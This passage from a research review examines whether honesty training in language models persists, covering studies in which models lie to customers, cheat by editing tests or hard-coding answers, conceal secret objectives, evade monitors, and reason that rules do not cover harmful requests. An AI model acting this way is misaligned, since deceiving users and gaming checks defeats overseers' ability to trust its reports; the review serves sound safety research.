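PPO reduced belief misalignment by 77.6 percent compared with the standard chat model. The PPO model's task reward was about a quarter lower, at 0.40, which the researchers don't consider a significant sacrifice. The honesty training may not have caused the drop, since the KTO model trained only for task success also ended at 0.40.

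The best result is also a weaker test of a penalty than it appears. The PPO run seems to have rewarded only low deception, because the study separately lists a run that combined low deception with task reward. If so, the model never had to give up task reward to be honest. In the combined KTO run, the two aims did conflict, and belief misalignment was still 0.29 after training.

These results don't show that the honesty transfers to other tasks. The researchers tested the trained models on new housing dialogues, with combinations of buyer preferences not seen in training, and scored deception with the same measure used in the training reward. They also built three other tasks, in which a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents bargain over items, but they tested only models without the honesty training on these. The standard chat model scored 0.49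 on housing but 0.13 on nutrition, so a low score on one task is a poor predictor of the score on another.

### When an imperfect lie detector produces honest models

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a harder case in which some lies go unpunished. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one conversation, a chief financial officer asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened with the app's recommendations. The assistant's instructions mention that the app recommended unsuitable content to minors. The truthful reply admits this and the deceptive one denies it.

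A lie detector that reads the model's internal activity checked the replies, and simulated raters then chose between them. The raters valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. If these values are treated as rewards, the stakes are 1 and the penalty is 3, so under the lying condition honesty should earn more reward than lying once the detector catches more than a third of lies.

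In practice, GRPO needed a much better detector. When the detector caught less than about 70 percent of the lies in the dataset, the trained models lied in more than 85 percent of their replies. When it caught 95 percent, one model lied in 8 percent of its replies. Penalized training can therefore leave a model telling lies that are harder to detect.

Accurate detection was one of three conditions that favored honest models. The second was a strong KL anchor. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, about 90 percent of replies were undetected lies when the anchor's coefficient β was below 0.05, but the lying rate fell toward zero as β rose. The anchor mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90 percent. The third was training on fixed examples. DPO, which learns from existing pairs of replies, held the lying rate below 25 percent at realistic detection rates.

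Each of these conditions can make a model honest without giving it a stable disposition to be honest. An accurate detector makes honesty earn more reward than lying. A strong anchor keeps the model close to a reference model that is already mostly honest. DPO doesn't let the model try its own lies and learn which ones earn reward. A later training run could remove any of these conditions by dropping the detector, weakening the anchor or letting the model learn from its own samples. Cundy and Gleave tested their models on held-out conversations from the same dataset, so their results also don't show whether the honesty would carry over to another task.

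### Less cheating on unfamiliar coding problems

Khalifa and colleagues tested a penalty's effect beyond the training task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with and without a penalty for cheating, on their Countdown-Code puzzles, where a model can cheat by editing the puzzle or its test. They then evaluated it on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and on the harder LeetCodeDataset, showing it up to three tests for each problem. Another language model flagged solutions that copied answers from those tests or returned fixed values just to pass them.

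After training without a penalty, 38 percent of the model's solutions that passed the visible HumanEval tests were cheats, as were 14 percent on LeetCodeDataset. Larger penalties in training lowered these rates to 15 and 3 percent. The unpenalized model cheated on the puzzles by rewriting the test, but on HumanEval it wrote the expected answers into its solutions. The penalty must therefore have done more than teach the model not to rewrite the test file.

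The penalty still didn't make the model more honest than it was at the start. Qwen cheated in 3 percent of its passing HumanEval solutions before any of this training, and the penalized model cheated five times as often. The penalty seems to have limited how much the model learned to cheat from the rest of the training.

The model learned that habit from very few examples. Before reinforcement learning, it was trained to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2 percent cheated. Reinforcement learning without a penalty then raised its cheating on the puzzles to over 96 percent. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before training, cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, although it would have earned as much reward as a real solution. This is close to the seeding test for exploration collapse, because the model rarely cheated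 unless it had first been trained on a few examples of cheating.

Another of their experiments shows how much a clean test result can depend on the prompt. During training, the researchers included a sentence telling models that they could override the test, and the models did so almost every time. When the researchers removed that sentence at test time, the same models almost never cheated, so a test without it would have made them look reliable.

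The benchmark results come from one model and rely on a language model to flag cheats, and its flags showed moderate to substantial agreement with human annotators. Copying test answers is only a partial stand-in for lying, because the solution passes for a working program but the model need not say anything false about it.

### Teaching a model to admit false answers

The widest transfer comes from a method that uses imitation instead of a penalty. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The assistant answers correctly in half of them and falsely in the other half. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The model learned to produce both the first answer and the honest reply, so it practiced giving false answers as well as admitting them.

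Li and colleagues then tested the model on much longer tasks with a secret objective. In one, the model books travel and has instructions to use only American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. In another, it works as a tutor and tries to get the user's email address. It also has instructions to keep the objective confidential. After 20 to 150 turns, the researchers asked it whether it had hidden goals.

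The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always did when it had one, and it falsely confessed in at most 1 percent of the cases where it had none. Its F1 score, which combines missed objectives and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, averaged 0.98. Under further questioning, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. In three of the four tasks, the fine-tuned model revealed just as much when the researchers gave it an innocent cover story to use.

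This honesty was limited to the model's answers to questions about itself. The fine-tuned model pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before and evaded a monitor just as often. A sales agent trained this way might mislead a customer about the battery and admit it only if someone asked. The fine-tuning also made the model less likely to follow a system instruction that conflicted with a user's request. It did so 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent. Some confessions may therefore have occurred because the model was less likely to follow the secrecy instruction, although Li and colleagues doubt this is the main cause.

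### Honesty training needs lies to correct

Li and colleagues also trained the model on the admissions alone. The false answers still appeared in the conversations, but the model didn't learn to produce them. Most of the transfer disappeared. The model admitted to hidden objectives much less often on two of the four tasks and revealed no details on any of them. Some of the transfer returned when the researchers added an instruction to answer falsely, which made the false answers more like the model's own.

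The likely reason is that GPT-4.1 was already honest about such answers, so training on admissions alone had almost nothing to correct. Asked whether its previous reply was true, it answered correctly 99 percent of the time. Fine-tuning it only to give false answers lowered this to 72 percent, where guessing would give 50. The full method therefore creates some dishonesty and then corrects it, and the correction seems to transfer.

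The same should be true of a penalty, although Li and colleagues didn't test one. GRPO learns only from sampled replies, so a penalty teaches the model nothing about lying on prompts where it already tells the truth. Penalized training therefore needs prompts that lead the model to lie.

What counts as a correction seems to depend on what the model believes. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. When they trained it to call its answers false, which was correct but contradicted its belief, most of the transfer disappeared. Much of it came back when they trained the model to report what it believed, even though that was wrong.

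A model that practices giving false answers during training may keep giving them afterward. Chaurasia, Tan and Li asked models simple factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 can answer, and a model trained with the original method got 43 percent of them wrong. Li and colleagues had found no significant loss of ability on three difficult benchmarks, so those tests did not detect the problem.

Chaurasia and colleagues therefore tried to teach the same honesty using mistakes that GPT-4.1 actually makes. They call this "on-policy" data and compare it with "off-policy" data, which uses the same questions but has as its false answer an option the model never chose in ten attempts. (Li and colleagues use "on-policy" differently, for any false answer that the model learns to produce.)

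| Model | Wrong answers to questions GPT-4.1 can answer | Admissions of wrong answers minus false admissions, under pressure to conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 9% | 5 points |
| Trained on its own mistakes | 11% | 5 points |
| Trained on answers it never gives | 48% | 48 points |

Training on real mistakes kept the model accurate. It also helped the model admit wrong answers when instructed only to defend them, but not when also instructed to conceal its mistakes. This honesty transferred much less well to tasks with hidden objectives, where the off-policy model was almost perfect. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the original method is suitable only for auditing, where a separate copy of the model answers questions about what the deployed one did.

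Chaurasia and colleagues compared wrong answers that the model gave 13 percent of the time with others it gave 65 percent of the time, and learning to admit either kind transferred about equally poorly. One possible explanation for the poor transfer is that a real mistake isn't a lie, so learning to admit it corrects no dishonesty. But if that fully explained the result, mistakes the model barely believes should transfer better than mistakes it firmly believes. The cause remains unclear, and the results come from one model and mostly one random seed. They suggest caution about judges that penalize every false statement, because training against honest mistakes may not have the same effect as training against lies.

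### What transfer can and cannot rule out

The model of Li and colleagues learned to admit false answers about school subjects and then also admitted secret objectives, so a rule about school subjects can't explain its behavior. Similarly, a habit of never answering "all day" to questions about the battery would not make the laptop agent honest about delivery dates, let alone about a secret instruction in a travel-booking task. Countdown-Code offers weaker evidence that a penalty can change more than a narrow habit. Its penalty reduced a form of cheating that the model had not used on the puzzles.

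Training may still suppress lying only in certain contexts, even if those contexts are broader than the training tasks. A model may tell the truth on an unfamiliar task because it infers that someone is grading honesty there, as Højmark and colleagues warn. It may also lie when a lie would achieve more. Under incentives of this kind in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the deception rate was 51 percent before any further training.

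A test with fixed weights can't measure resistance to later training, because it doesn't show how the weights would change if lies earned reward. If two agents that sell laptops each lied once in 1,000 replies, on every kind of question, they would do equally well on any test of transfer. But if a later training run rewarded sales and ignored lies, one might relapse much sooner than the other, for example because each successful lie changed its weights more.

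If training on a few hundred factual questions can make a model more honest in long agent tasks, training on a few hundred rewarded lies might make it less honest just as broadly. Khalifa and colleagues saw something like this when cheating that a model learned on arithmetic puzzles spread to ordinary programming problems.

Transfer from honesty training on other topics may still delay a relapse by making lies rarer. If it lowers the rate of lies about delivery dates from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the softmax formula predicts that later training on delivery questions would need nearly 80 times as many steps before half of the replies were lies. This prediction doesn't apply if the new training data already contains some successful lies.

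## Tests in which lying is made to pay more

An evaluator can also test whether a trained model starts to lie when lying would gain it more. The model's weights stay fixed in such a test, so the evaluator can only describe the larger gain in the prompt, which is not the same as rewarding lies more during training.

### A gain in the prompt is not a reward

If the laptop agent reads that a bonus depends on one more sale, it might lie more even though it receives no bonus. It may know from human writing how desperate salespeople behave, take the sentence as an order to sell harder, or believe a grader will count the sale. It might instead ignore the sentence, or suspect a test and become more careful. When Bottman and Oblomkov changed the payoffs during training, the rewards changed their models' weights directly, so the models didn't have to understand the payoffs.

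The predicted tipping point, where the gain from a lie exceeds the expected penalty, therefore applies to a gain stated in a prompt only if the model treats that gain as reward. A model that refuses to lie when a prompt offers $100,000 could still learn to lie in a training run that rewards lies slightly more than the truth.

### Agents that know what the customer is owed

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* tests models on KnownLieBench, a benchmark in which they work in customer service for eight kinds of business. In 64 of its 112 cases, a written rule entitles the customer to what they want, such as a refund to their card. Before the conversation, the researchers show the model the policy and the customer's record, tell it that nothing is at stake, and ask what the customer is entitled to. They score the conversation for lying only if the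 model answered correctly.

The model then talks to a customer played by another model. In the control condition, it is told to resolve the request accurately and according to policy. In the incentive condition for refunds, it is told that a cash refund will count against its record and that its objective is to avoid one "by any means available". The instructions don't mention lying.

In the control condition, none of the 16 models with reported results lied in more than 2.1 percent of conversations. With the incentive, lying rates among 18 models ranged from zero for GPT-5.5 to about 54 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This rise can't be attributed to the stated gain alone, because the incentive prompt also gives the agent an objective that conflicts with the customer's rights, and some models may have been following that objective. The test also checks only whether the model knows the entitlement,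 not whether it knows every fee or deadline an agent might invent. About a third of the lies occurred in conversations where the agent mentioned at some point what the customer was owed.

Models lied about as often to distrustful customers as to trusting ones, even though trusting customers were more likely to believe the lies. Among the 11 models that lied most, lies succeeded about 18 percent of the time with distrustful customers and 58 percent with trusting ones, but the lying rate stayed near 38 percent with both. A model that weighed its chances of success would be expected to lie more to trusting customers, although it could judge their trust only from what they wrote.

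### Honesty training that lowered the rate a little

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which lied in 51 percent of conversations with the incentive. They trained some versions on conversations that ended well for the customer and others on conversations that ended well for the company. They trained a second set on a judge's labels of which conversations contained lies. The table gives the percentage-point change in the lying rate on new cases.

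| Method | Source of the reward | Trained for honesty | Trained for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the best conversations | Outcome | −11 | +1 |
| DPO | Outcome | −5 | 0 |
| Imitating the best conversations | Judge's lie labels | −2 | +5 |
| DPO | Judge's lie labels | −1 | +8 |
| GRPO, 50 steps | Outcome | −2 | +2 |

Only the drop of 11 points, to a lying rate of 40 percent, is statistically clear, with a 95 percent interval from 3 to 18 points. Four other comparisons on Qwen3.5-27B also showed no clear change. Chance may have contributed to the one positive result, because there were 14 comparisons and no correction for their number. Training on the judge's lie labels, which come closest to an honesty penalty, made almost no difference.

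The null results are weak evidence too. The researchers trained only small add-on modules, used two seeds per version and did not tune the learning rates. Only 10 percent of the untrained model's attempts produced conversations that ended the company's way, so the company-directed versions had few examples to imitate. Because every version faced the same incentive, the results can't show whether honesty training would hold up better or worse at higher stakes.

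### False messages in two-player games

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) varied the payoffs of the games that models played. In each game, a model chooses A or B and sends the other player a message about its choice, and then the other player chooses. The prompt contains no instruction to deceive. In Matching Pennies, the players' interests conflict, so a false message can increase the model's payoff. In Stag Hunt, both players can get their best result by cooperating. In Nihilism, every payoff is zero.

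Of 18 models, 11 misstated their choice significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in Nihilism, but only four did so more often than in Stag Hunt. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the effect of payoffs remained in four models. In another version of Matching Pennies, the payoffs were the same but the other player chose before the message arrived, so a lie could not help. Eleven models sent more false messages when the message could still influence the other player's choice.

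The small difference from Stag Hunt is puzzling because lying should help little there. In 244 trials, a model announced the cooperative choice and then made the safe one, while the reverse happened in only 66. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models may have been protecting themselves against an unreliable partner or handling the numbers poorly. They propose testing a continuum of payoffs between the two games.

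A false message in a game may also be less deliberate than it looks. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) examined games in which models made public promises and could then break them for a better payoff. Most of the models broke their promises without recognizing it. Such a model may respond to payoffs without weighing honesty against them.

### Putting a price on honesty

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the size of a stated gain. In one dilemma, a manager praises the narrator for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the narrator a raise. The researchers set this cost at six levels from $1,000 to $100,000. They asked the model to choose between the honest and the deceptive option, and recorded the probability it gave each, either immediately or after it had written out some reasoning.

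Without reasoning, models favored the honest option about 80 percent of the time, and they tended to favor it less when the narrator stood to lose more by being honest. The Gemma models in particular recommended deception more as that loss grew. However, the loss falls on the narrator rather than the model, and recommending a lie to someone else is different from telling one.

Reasoning made the models more honest, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. The arguments in the reasoning don't fully explain this. When another model read Gemma 27B's reasoning up to the point of decision, it correctly predicted 97 percent of the honest recommendations but only 53 percent of the deceptive ones, which is about as good as guessing.

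Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so almost any disturbance, including reasoning, tends to move the model back to honesty. Rewording the dilemma, sampling the answer again, and adding noise to the model's internal activity while it reasoned all reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones.

Part of this asymmetry could arise because honest answers are more common. If a model answered every dilemma honestly 80 percent of the time, at random, a new sample would reverse 80 percent of its deceptive answers and only 20 percent of its honest ones. Another of the researchers' tests is less open to this objection. They moved step by step between the model's internal states just before two answers of the same kind. Gemma 3 12B kept its answer along every path between two honest states, but its answer changed somewhere along 16 percent of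 the paths between deceptive ones. Qwen 3 4B showed no such difference until the researchers added noise.

Reasoning doesn't always make models more honest. In Taylor and Bergen's Matching Pennies game, versions of Qwen and Mistral models trained to reason sent more false messages than the ordinary versions. Perhaps reasoning helps a model recall good advice in a moral dilemma but helps it find the winning move in a competitive game. The comparison between the two settings is loose, because training a model to reason changes more than asking it to reason does.

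### Pressure to succeed

In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent models 1,532 pairs of ordinary work tasks. One version of each task was neutral, and the other added pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive unnoticed, or a conflict between goals. Every model deceived more often in the second version. The average increase was largest on long tasks, at 56 percentage points.

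A low deception rate in the neutral version of a task did not reliably predict a low rate in the altered version. On long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3 percent of the neutral versions and nearly all of the altered ones, while Claude Opus 5 went from 58 to 83 percent. Ranking the two models on the neutral tasks alone would have wrongly suggested that Grok 4.5 would deceive less under pressure.

Models can also deceive often without added inducement. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for software work that was impossible as specified, and counted a response as deceptive if the model recognized the problem but presented the goal as achievable. With a neutral request, the overall rate was 50 percent. When the user openly asked for help misleading others, for example by making up test results, the models helped 64 percent of the time. Evaluators therefore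 need to know the rate without pressure to interpret a high rate under pressure.

Ozer and Nti (2026) took their hypotheses in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* from criminology, including the theory that strain makes people more likely to break rules. They first asked seven models whether they would take shortcuts such as marking a failing test as skipped. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas. When told to assume human impulses, they chose it in 64 of 700, and each step up in pressure raised the odds of choosing it by 40 percent.

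The researchers then gave five of these models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. A model cheated if it edited the faulty test or changed its program to pass it. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6, which had chosen no shortcuts in 200 dilemmas, cheated in 86 percent of its attempts.

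Pressure seemed to increase cheating, but the planned test was not significant after correction (odds ratio 1.76, adjusted p = 0.093). In a later, exploratory analysis of the three models that cheated, telling them they had repeatedly failed raised their cheating rate from 68 to 86 percent, while a threat of shutdown had no effect. If the models had been weighing consequences, the threat of shutdown should have mattered at least as much as being told they had failed.

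The claim that all tests passed was often literally true, but these three models clearly explained the conflict in only 27 percent of their cheating attempts. The cheating also depended on unclear instructions. When Ozer and Nti told the models that the specification takes priority and that they should report any conflict, none of seven models cheated in 280 attempts, with or without the pressure of repeated failure. Much of the original cheating may therefore have been a choice between two instructions, not a response to what cheating would gain.

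### When "high stakes" means possible harm

People also call a situation high-stakes when a mistake could do serious harm, even if a lie would gain nothing. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) mainly built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect conversations that were high-stakes in this sense. They also had GPT-4o rate the stakes of prompts from several deception datasets and compared the ratings with how deceptively Llama-3.3-70B had behaved.

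The relation between stakes and deception differed across datasets. Deception rose with the stakes in a set of prompts that encouraged lying and in tests where the model could hide its abilities. Role-playing scenarios and the benchmark of Ren and colleagues showed no clear relation. In a dataset about reporting possible rule violations to an auditor, deception fell as the stakes rose, perhaps because the model was more willing to report serious violations. McKenzie and colleagues call the overall relation "still very unclear". Possible harm gives a model a reason to be honest as well as a reason to lie, so testing the effect of gain requires keeping the harm constant.

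### Flat, gradual and sudden responses

If an evaluator raised the stated gain from lying in small steps, the lying rate could stay flat, rise gradually or jump at some point. Each of these results would have more than one possible explanation.

| Lying as the stated gain grows | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Flat | A stable disposition, indifference to gains described in a prompt, or a tipping point beyond the range tested |
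| Gradual rise | A trade-off between gain and honesty in each situation, or many situations with different tipping points |
| Sudden rise | A fixed price for honesty, or a point at which the model reads the prompt differently, for example as an order to lie |

Most of the experiments compare only two conditions, with and without an inducement, so they can't show whether lying rises gradually or suddenly as the inducement grows. The five levels of pressure in Ozer and Nti's dilemmas were different kinds of pressure, such as a deadline and a threat of shutdown, not increasing amounts of one kind.

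If models respond to stakes as people seem to, a difference in behavior between Matching Pennies and a game with no payoffs would also not predict the effect of making the payoffs ten times larger. *Does the truth come naturally?* (Capraro, 2016) summarizes earlier experiments suggesting that people's behavior in economic games changes between no stakes and small ones, then stays about the same over a wide middle range. It may change again when the stakes are near a month's salary, though studies disagree on this.

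Yuan and colleagues did vary one cost over several levels, and the Gemma models' recommendations changed with it. The results don't show whether the change was gradual, because an average over many dilemmas can hide sudden changes in individual ones. For example, if the laptop agent starts lying about the battery at a bonus of $100, about delivery dates at $1,000 and about the warranty at $10,000, its average lying rate climbs steadily even though its answer to each question changes suddenly.

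To see the shape, an evaluator would have to plot each situation separately, using several wordings at each bonus level and a new conversation for each level. Ozer and Nti measured models' impatience, meaning how strongly they preferred a small immediate reward to a larger later one. Adding a sentence about pressure raised impatience 2.8-fold in a new conversation, but 12.6-fold when the sentence came after the model's earlier answers to the same questions. The models apparently took the repetition as a request to answer differently, and an evaluator who raised the bonus within one conversation might get the same effect.

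If a model's deception rate stays flat on one task as the inducement to lie grows, that is limited evidence about other tasks. In tests by Xu and colleagues, added inducements raised GLM 5.3-Flash's deception rate by 8 points on coding tasks but by 61 points on long tasks.

### Models with unknown training histories

None of these experiments tested a model publicly known to have been trained with an honesty penalty of a specific size. Most of the models are commercial or open-weight systems whose developers have not published every reward they used. The fine-tuned versions in KnownLieBench are the only models whose honesty training is documented, and none of them had a penalty subtracted from its reward.

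The results therefore show how current models respond when told that lying brings a gain, but not whether honesty learned under a penalty lasts. A model that never lies for a bonus may have learned this from a penalty, from examples of honest behavior, or from training that never rewarded lying. If a model lies under pressure, it may never have been penalized for lying, so the lie doesn't show that trained honesty failed to last.

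A more informative experiment would train three copies of one model, one with no penalty for lying, one with a small penalty and one with a large penalty. It would then give them all the same prompts, with the same series of increasing gains from lying. If the penalty had produced a stable disposition, the penalized copies should stay honest throughout the series. If they had only learned to weigh the gain against the penalty, both should eventually lie, but the copy trained with the large penalty should start at a larger gain.

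## Reinforcement learning that continues after honesty training

Developers often keep training a model after teaching it honesty, and the later rewards may not depend on honesty. A coding run, for example, might reward working programs without scoring what the model says about them. Later rewards may also encourage the model to go against what it learned, as they would if the laptop agent earned a commission on sales it made by lying. Brennan and colleagues' small networks faced this second kind of reward, since their sandbox rewarded the task action every time.

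The lying condition predicts a relapse only when lies earn more reward than honest answers. In the coding run, lies are neither rewarded nor penalized, so training should not directly change how often the model lies. It could still do so indirectly, because the same weights produce the model's programs and its answers to questions. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran both kinds of later training on the same models and measured lying after each.

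### A constitution with an honesty rule

The researchers started from gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They gave it character training, which teaches a model to follow a written description of its character, called a constitution. Their constitution has five rules. The model should be honest, never game an evaluation, avoid helping anyone cause serious harm, favor America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so those two rules make it easy to see how much of the constitution a model has learned and kept.

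The honesty rule forbids the model from saying things it believes are false, from misleading by implication or omission, and from misreporting what it did or how confident it is. The model must also behave the same whether or not it believes anyone is observing it. The support agent that praised a "responsive panel" when asked about a touchscreen would have broken this rule without stating anything false.

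The constitution has three versions, which differ in the reasons they give for the rules. The "bare rules" version gives none, and the "assigned rules" version tells the model to obey because its constitution says so. The "value-grounded rules" version derives the other rules from loyalty to America, arguing for instance that Americans can outcompete foreigners only if their AI tells them the truth.

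Training had three stages:

1. The model trained on 25 million tokens (word fragments) of invented documents, such as reports and forum discussions, that describe ChatGPT following the rules.
2. It imitated 5,104 example answers. About 40 percent answered questions to which a rule applied, and the rest solved mathematics and coding problems. The original model had written these answers with the constitution in its instructions, which the researchers then removed.
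3. It went through 60 steps of GRPO, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging its answers. An answer earned 1 if it broke no rule and helped the user, and otherwise 0. Mathematics and coding answers also had to be correct.

In the last stage, the model loses its whole reward if the judge recognizes a lie, so the rule works much like an honesty penalty. But the judge sees only the final answer, not what the model believes, so it may punish an honest mistake and miss a plausible lie.

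### Lying before and after the later training

Khursheed and colleagues measured lying with MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues that checks whether a model's statements contradict what it otherwise says it believes. They used only the questions about facts, in which the prompt pushes the model to tell the person it is talking to something it believes is false. They also replaced the benchmark's own judges with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so their rates aren't directly comparable with other published results.

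The assigned-rules and value-grounded models then went through 50 steps of one of two kinds of coding training. The ordinary kind used bug-fixing tasks from the SWE-smith collection. The program restored the original tests before grading, so the model gained nothing by editing them. The other kind used tasks that a model can pass by cheating, for example by editing the test cases. These tasks come from *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt, 2026). Neither kind included the constitution judge.

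| Lying rate on MASK | After character training | After ordinary coding training | After training that rewards hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| Value-grounded rules | 18.2% | 22.7% | 20.0% |

Lying rose even when nothing in the later training rewarded cheating. Averaged over the two models, it rose by 5.6 points after ordinary coding training and by 6.3 points after training that rewards hacking, so the reward for hacking made little difference on average. But its effect differed between the models. The assigned-rules model lied most after the hacking tasks, while the value-grounded model lied less after them than after ordinary coding. Some of these differences may be chance, because the ordinary training was run only once per model, and the hacking figures average two usable runs for one model and three for the other.

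The 18 percent figures are also a poor measure of trained honesty. Lying had fallen after the first two stages of character training, but it returned close to the original model's rate during the third, while the judge was grading honesty. One likely reason the grading didn't prevent this is that the questions in that stage gave the model little motive to lie. Khursheed and colleagues had asked for ordinary, useful requests and excluded role-play, whereas MASK puts the model under pressure. With few such lies to penalize, the honesty reward may have had almost no effect on the kind of lie that MASK measures. This doesn't explain why lying increased, but perhaps the requirement to be helpful made the models more willing to go along with any prompt.

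On this test, most of the honesty gained in training had disappeared before the coding tasks began, and the coding tasks then pushed lying somewhat above its original level. The researchers didn't put the original model through ordinary coding training, so we can't tell whether the earlier honesty training slowed the rise.

This seems to be the closest anyone has come to training a model under an honesty penalty, removing the penalty, and measuring lies after more reinforcement learning. It differs from the full experiment because the judge enforced five rules at once, the later tasks did not reward the kind of lie that MASK measures, and the researchers did not track lying during the runs.

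### When the later reward pays for harmful answers

Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded the models for breaking the rule against harm. They had another model rewrite harmful requests as mathematics problems, with variables and something to maximize. They then rewarded the models for answering these versions fully and penalized them for answering the same requests when they were written in plain words.

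| Share of rewritten requests answered harmfully | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained models | at most 1.4% | 60% on average | 85–91% |

Character training seemed to give partial protection after 60 steps, but it had only delayed the change. The rule against harm did not cause the delay, since a model trained on a constitution without that rule went from less than 1 percent harmful answers to 59 percent after 60 steps, about the same as the others. Reduced exploration would explain the delay, because training can only reinforce harmful answers that the model produces. If a model gives harmful answers 8 percent of the time, about three-quarters of groups of 16 answers contain at least one, but at 1 percent only about one group in seven does. These figures are rough because the researchers measured the starting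 rates on different requests from those used in training.

However, a rate near zero did not prevent learning. In another run, the request followed a paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the model's graders. The original model gave no harmful answers to the test requests with this paragraph, but after 150 steps of training it answered 96 percent of them harmfully. The judge gave partial credit for partly useful answers, which may have helped, because the model could score higher by complying a little before it ever complied fully. The same could happen with lying, where an agent that never says "all day" might first learn that a vague answer about the battery sells better than a plain one, and reach the lie in small steps.

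This training affected lying differently than the coding tasks did. All the models started with similar rates of lying on MASK, but the rate rose in the original model and barely rose in the character-trained ones. This is the study's best evidence that some honesty lasted. MASK prompts push a model to deceive someone, so training that rewards compliance with harmful requests might well make a model more willing to comply with those prompts too. Character training seems to have limited that effect.

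### What else lasted

Training on the hackable tasks taught every model to cheat in similar settings. The researchers tested this with coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one such benchmark, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. The assigned-rules model cheated 52 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent after ordinary coding training. The value-grounded model cheated 13 percent of the time, compared with 6.4 percent after ordinary coding training. The gap between the two character-trained models is no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

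More of the effect of character training lasted on School of Reward Hacks, a test unlike the coding tasks. It consists mostly of short writing assignments whose prompts describe a flawed way of grading, such as counting grateful phrases in a thank-you note. After training on hackable code, the character-trained models exploited these flaws about half as often as the original model did after the same training.

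Models mostly kept their cheese preferences through later training, but their preference for American companies often eroded, even when no reward opposed it. Before the later training, they almost always chose the American company. After ordinary coding training, the assigned-rules model did so 59.5 percent of the time and the value-grounded model 77 percent. Khursheed and colleagues don't explain why one preference lasted better than the other.

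By contrast, only an opposing reward made models behave worse as agents, for example by leaking confidential documents to outsiders. Training that rewarded harmful answers raised the rate of such actions in every model, while ordinary coding training did not raise it. Lying on MASK was more like the preference for America, since it changed even when the later rewards had nothing to do with lying.

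Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures in a training run make a trait more common. Applying this method to the ordinary coding run might show whether lying rose because it accompanied something that earned reward.

### Reasoning that a rule does not apply

The character-trained models seemed to retain their rules. After 120 steps of the training that rewarded harmful answers, 92 percent of their harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules didn't cover the request. One model reasoned that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon", and another that using stolen credit cards was acceptable because the crime wasn't lethal. Only 34 percent of the original model's harmful answers came after this kind of reasoning, and it often treated the request as an ordinary optimization problem.

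This gap exists partly because the character-trained models' reasoning more often included concerns about the request. Those concerns, either that the request was harmful or about whether to answer it, appeared in about 86 percent of their seriously harmful answers, compared with 24 percent of the original model's. Among the answers with such concerns, the character-trained models still narrowed the rule more often, in 72 percent of cases compared with 25 percent for the original model.

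Reminding the model of its constitution helped only a little. Khursheed and colleagues either put the constitution back into the instructions or began the model's reasoning with a sentence about checking the request against it. Harmful answers became less common in nearly every run, but most of the effect of the training remained, because rereading a rule does little for a model that has learned to reinterpret it.

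No one checked the reasoning behind the lies on MASK in the same way, but an honesty rule would be just as easy to interpret narrowly. The laptop agent could reason that "all day" is a figure of speech, or that a customer who doesn't ask follow-up questions doesn't care about the exact number. Such a model would still state its rules correctly if evaluators asked for them.

*Character training can mitigate reward hacking, but can also make it harder to detect* (Colognese and Ward, 2026) reports a related experiment on models trained to have characters that were for, against or neutral about cheating. As Khursheed and colleagues describe it, reinforcement learning then rewarded all of them for hacking. The anti-cheating models that learned to hack showed more motivated reasoning and more often hacked without mentioning it in their reasoning. These models had learned a single trait by imitating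 examples, with no documents or rewards to reinforce it.

Khursheed and colleagues also found that monitors missed more of the character-trained models' hacks, but here the reason was that these models had mostly hacked on tasks where cheating is harder to spot. On the 70 tasks in one benchmark where every model hacked, the monitors caught all the models about equally often, so there is little sign that the character-trained models had learned to hide their hacks. Either way, a developer who relies on a monitor could overestimate how much of the training lasted.

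### Keeping the constitution in the reward

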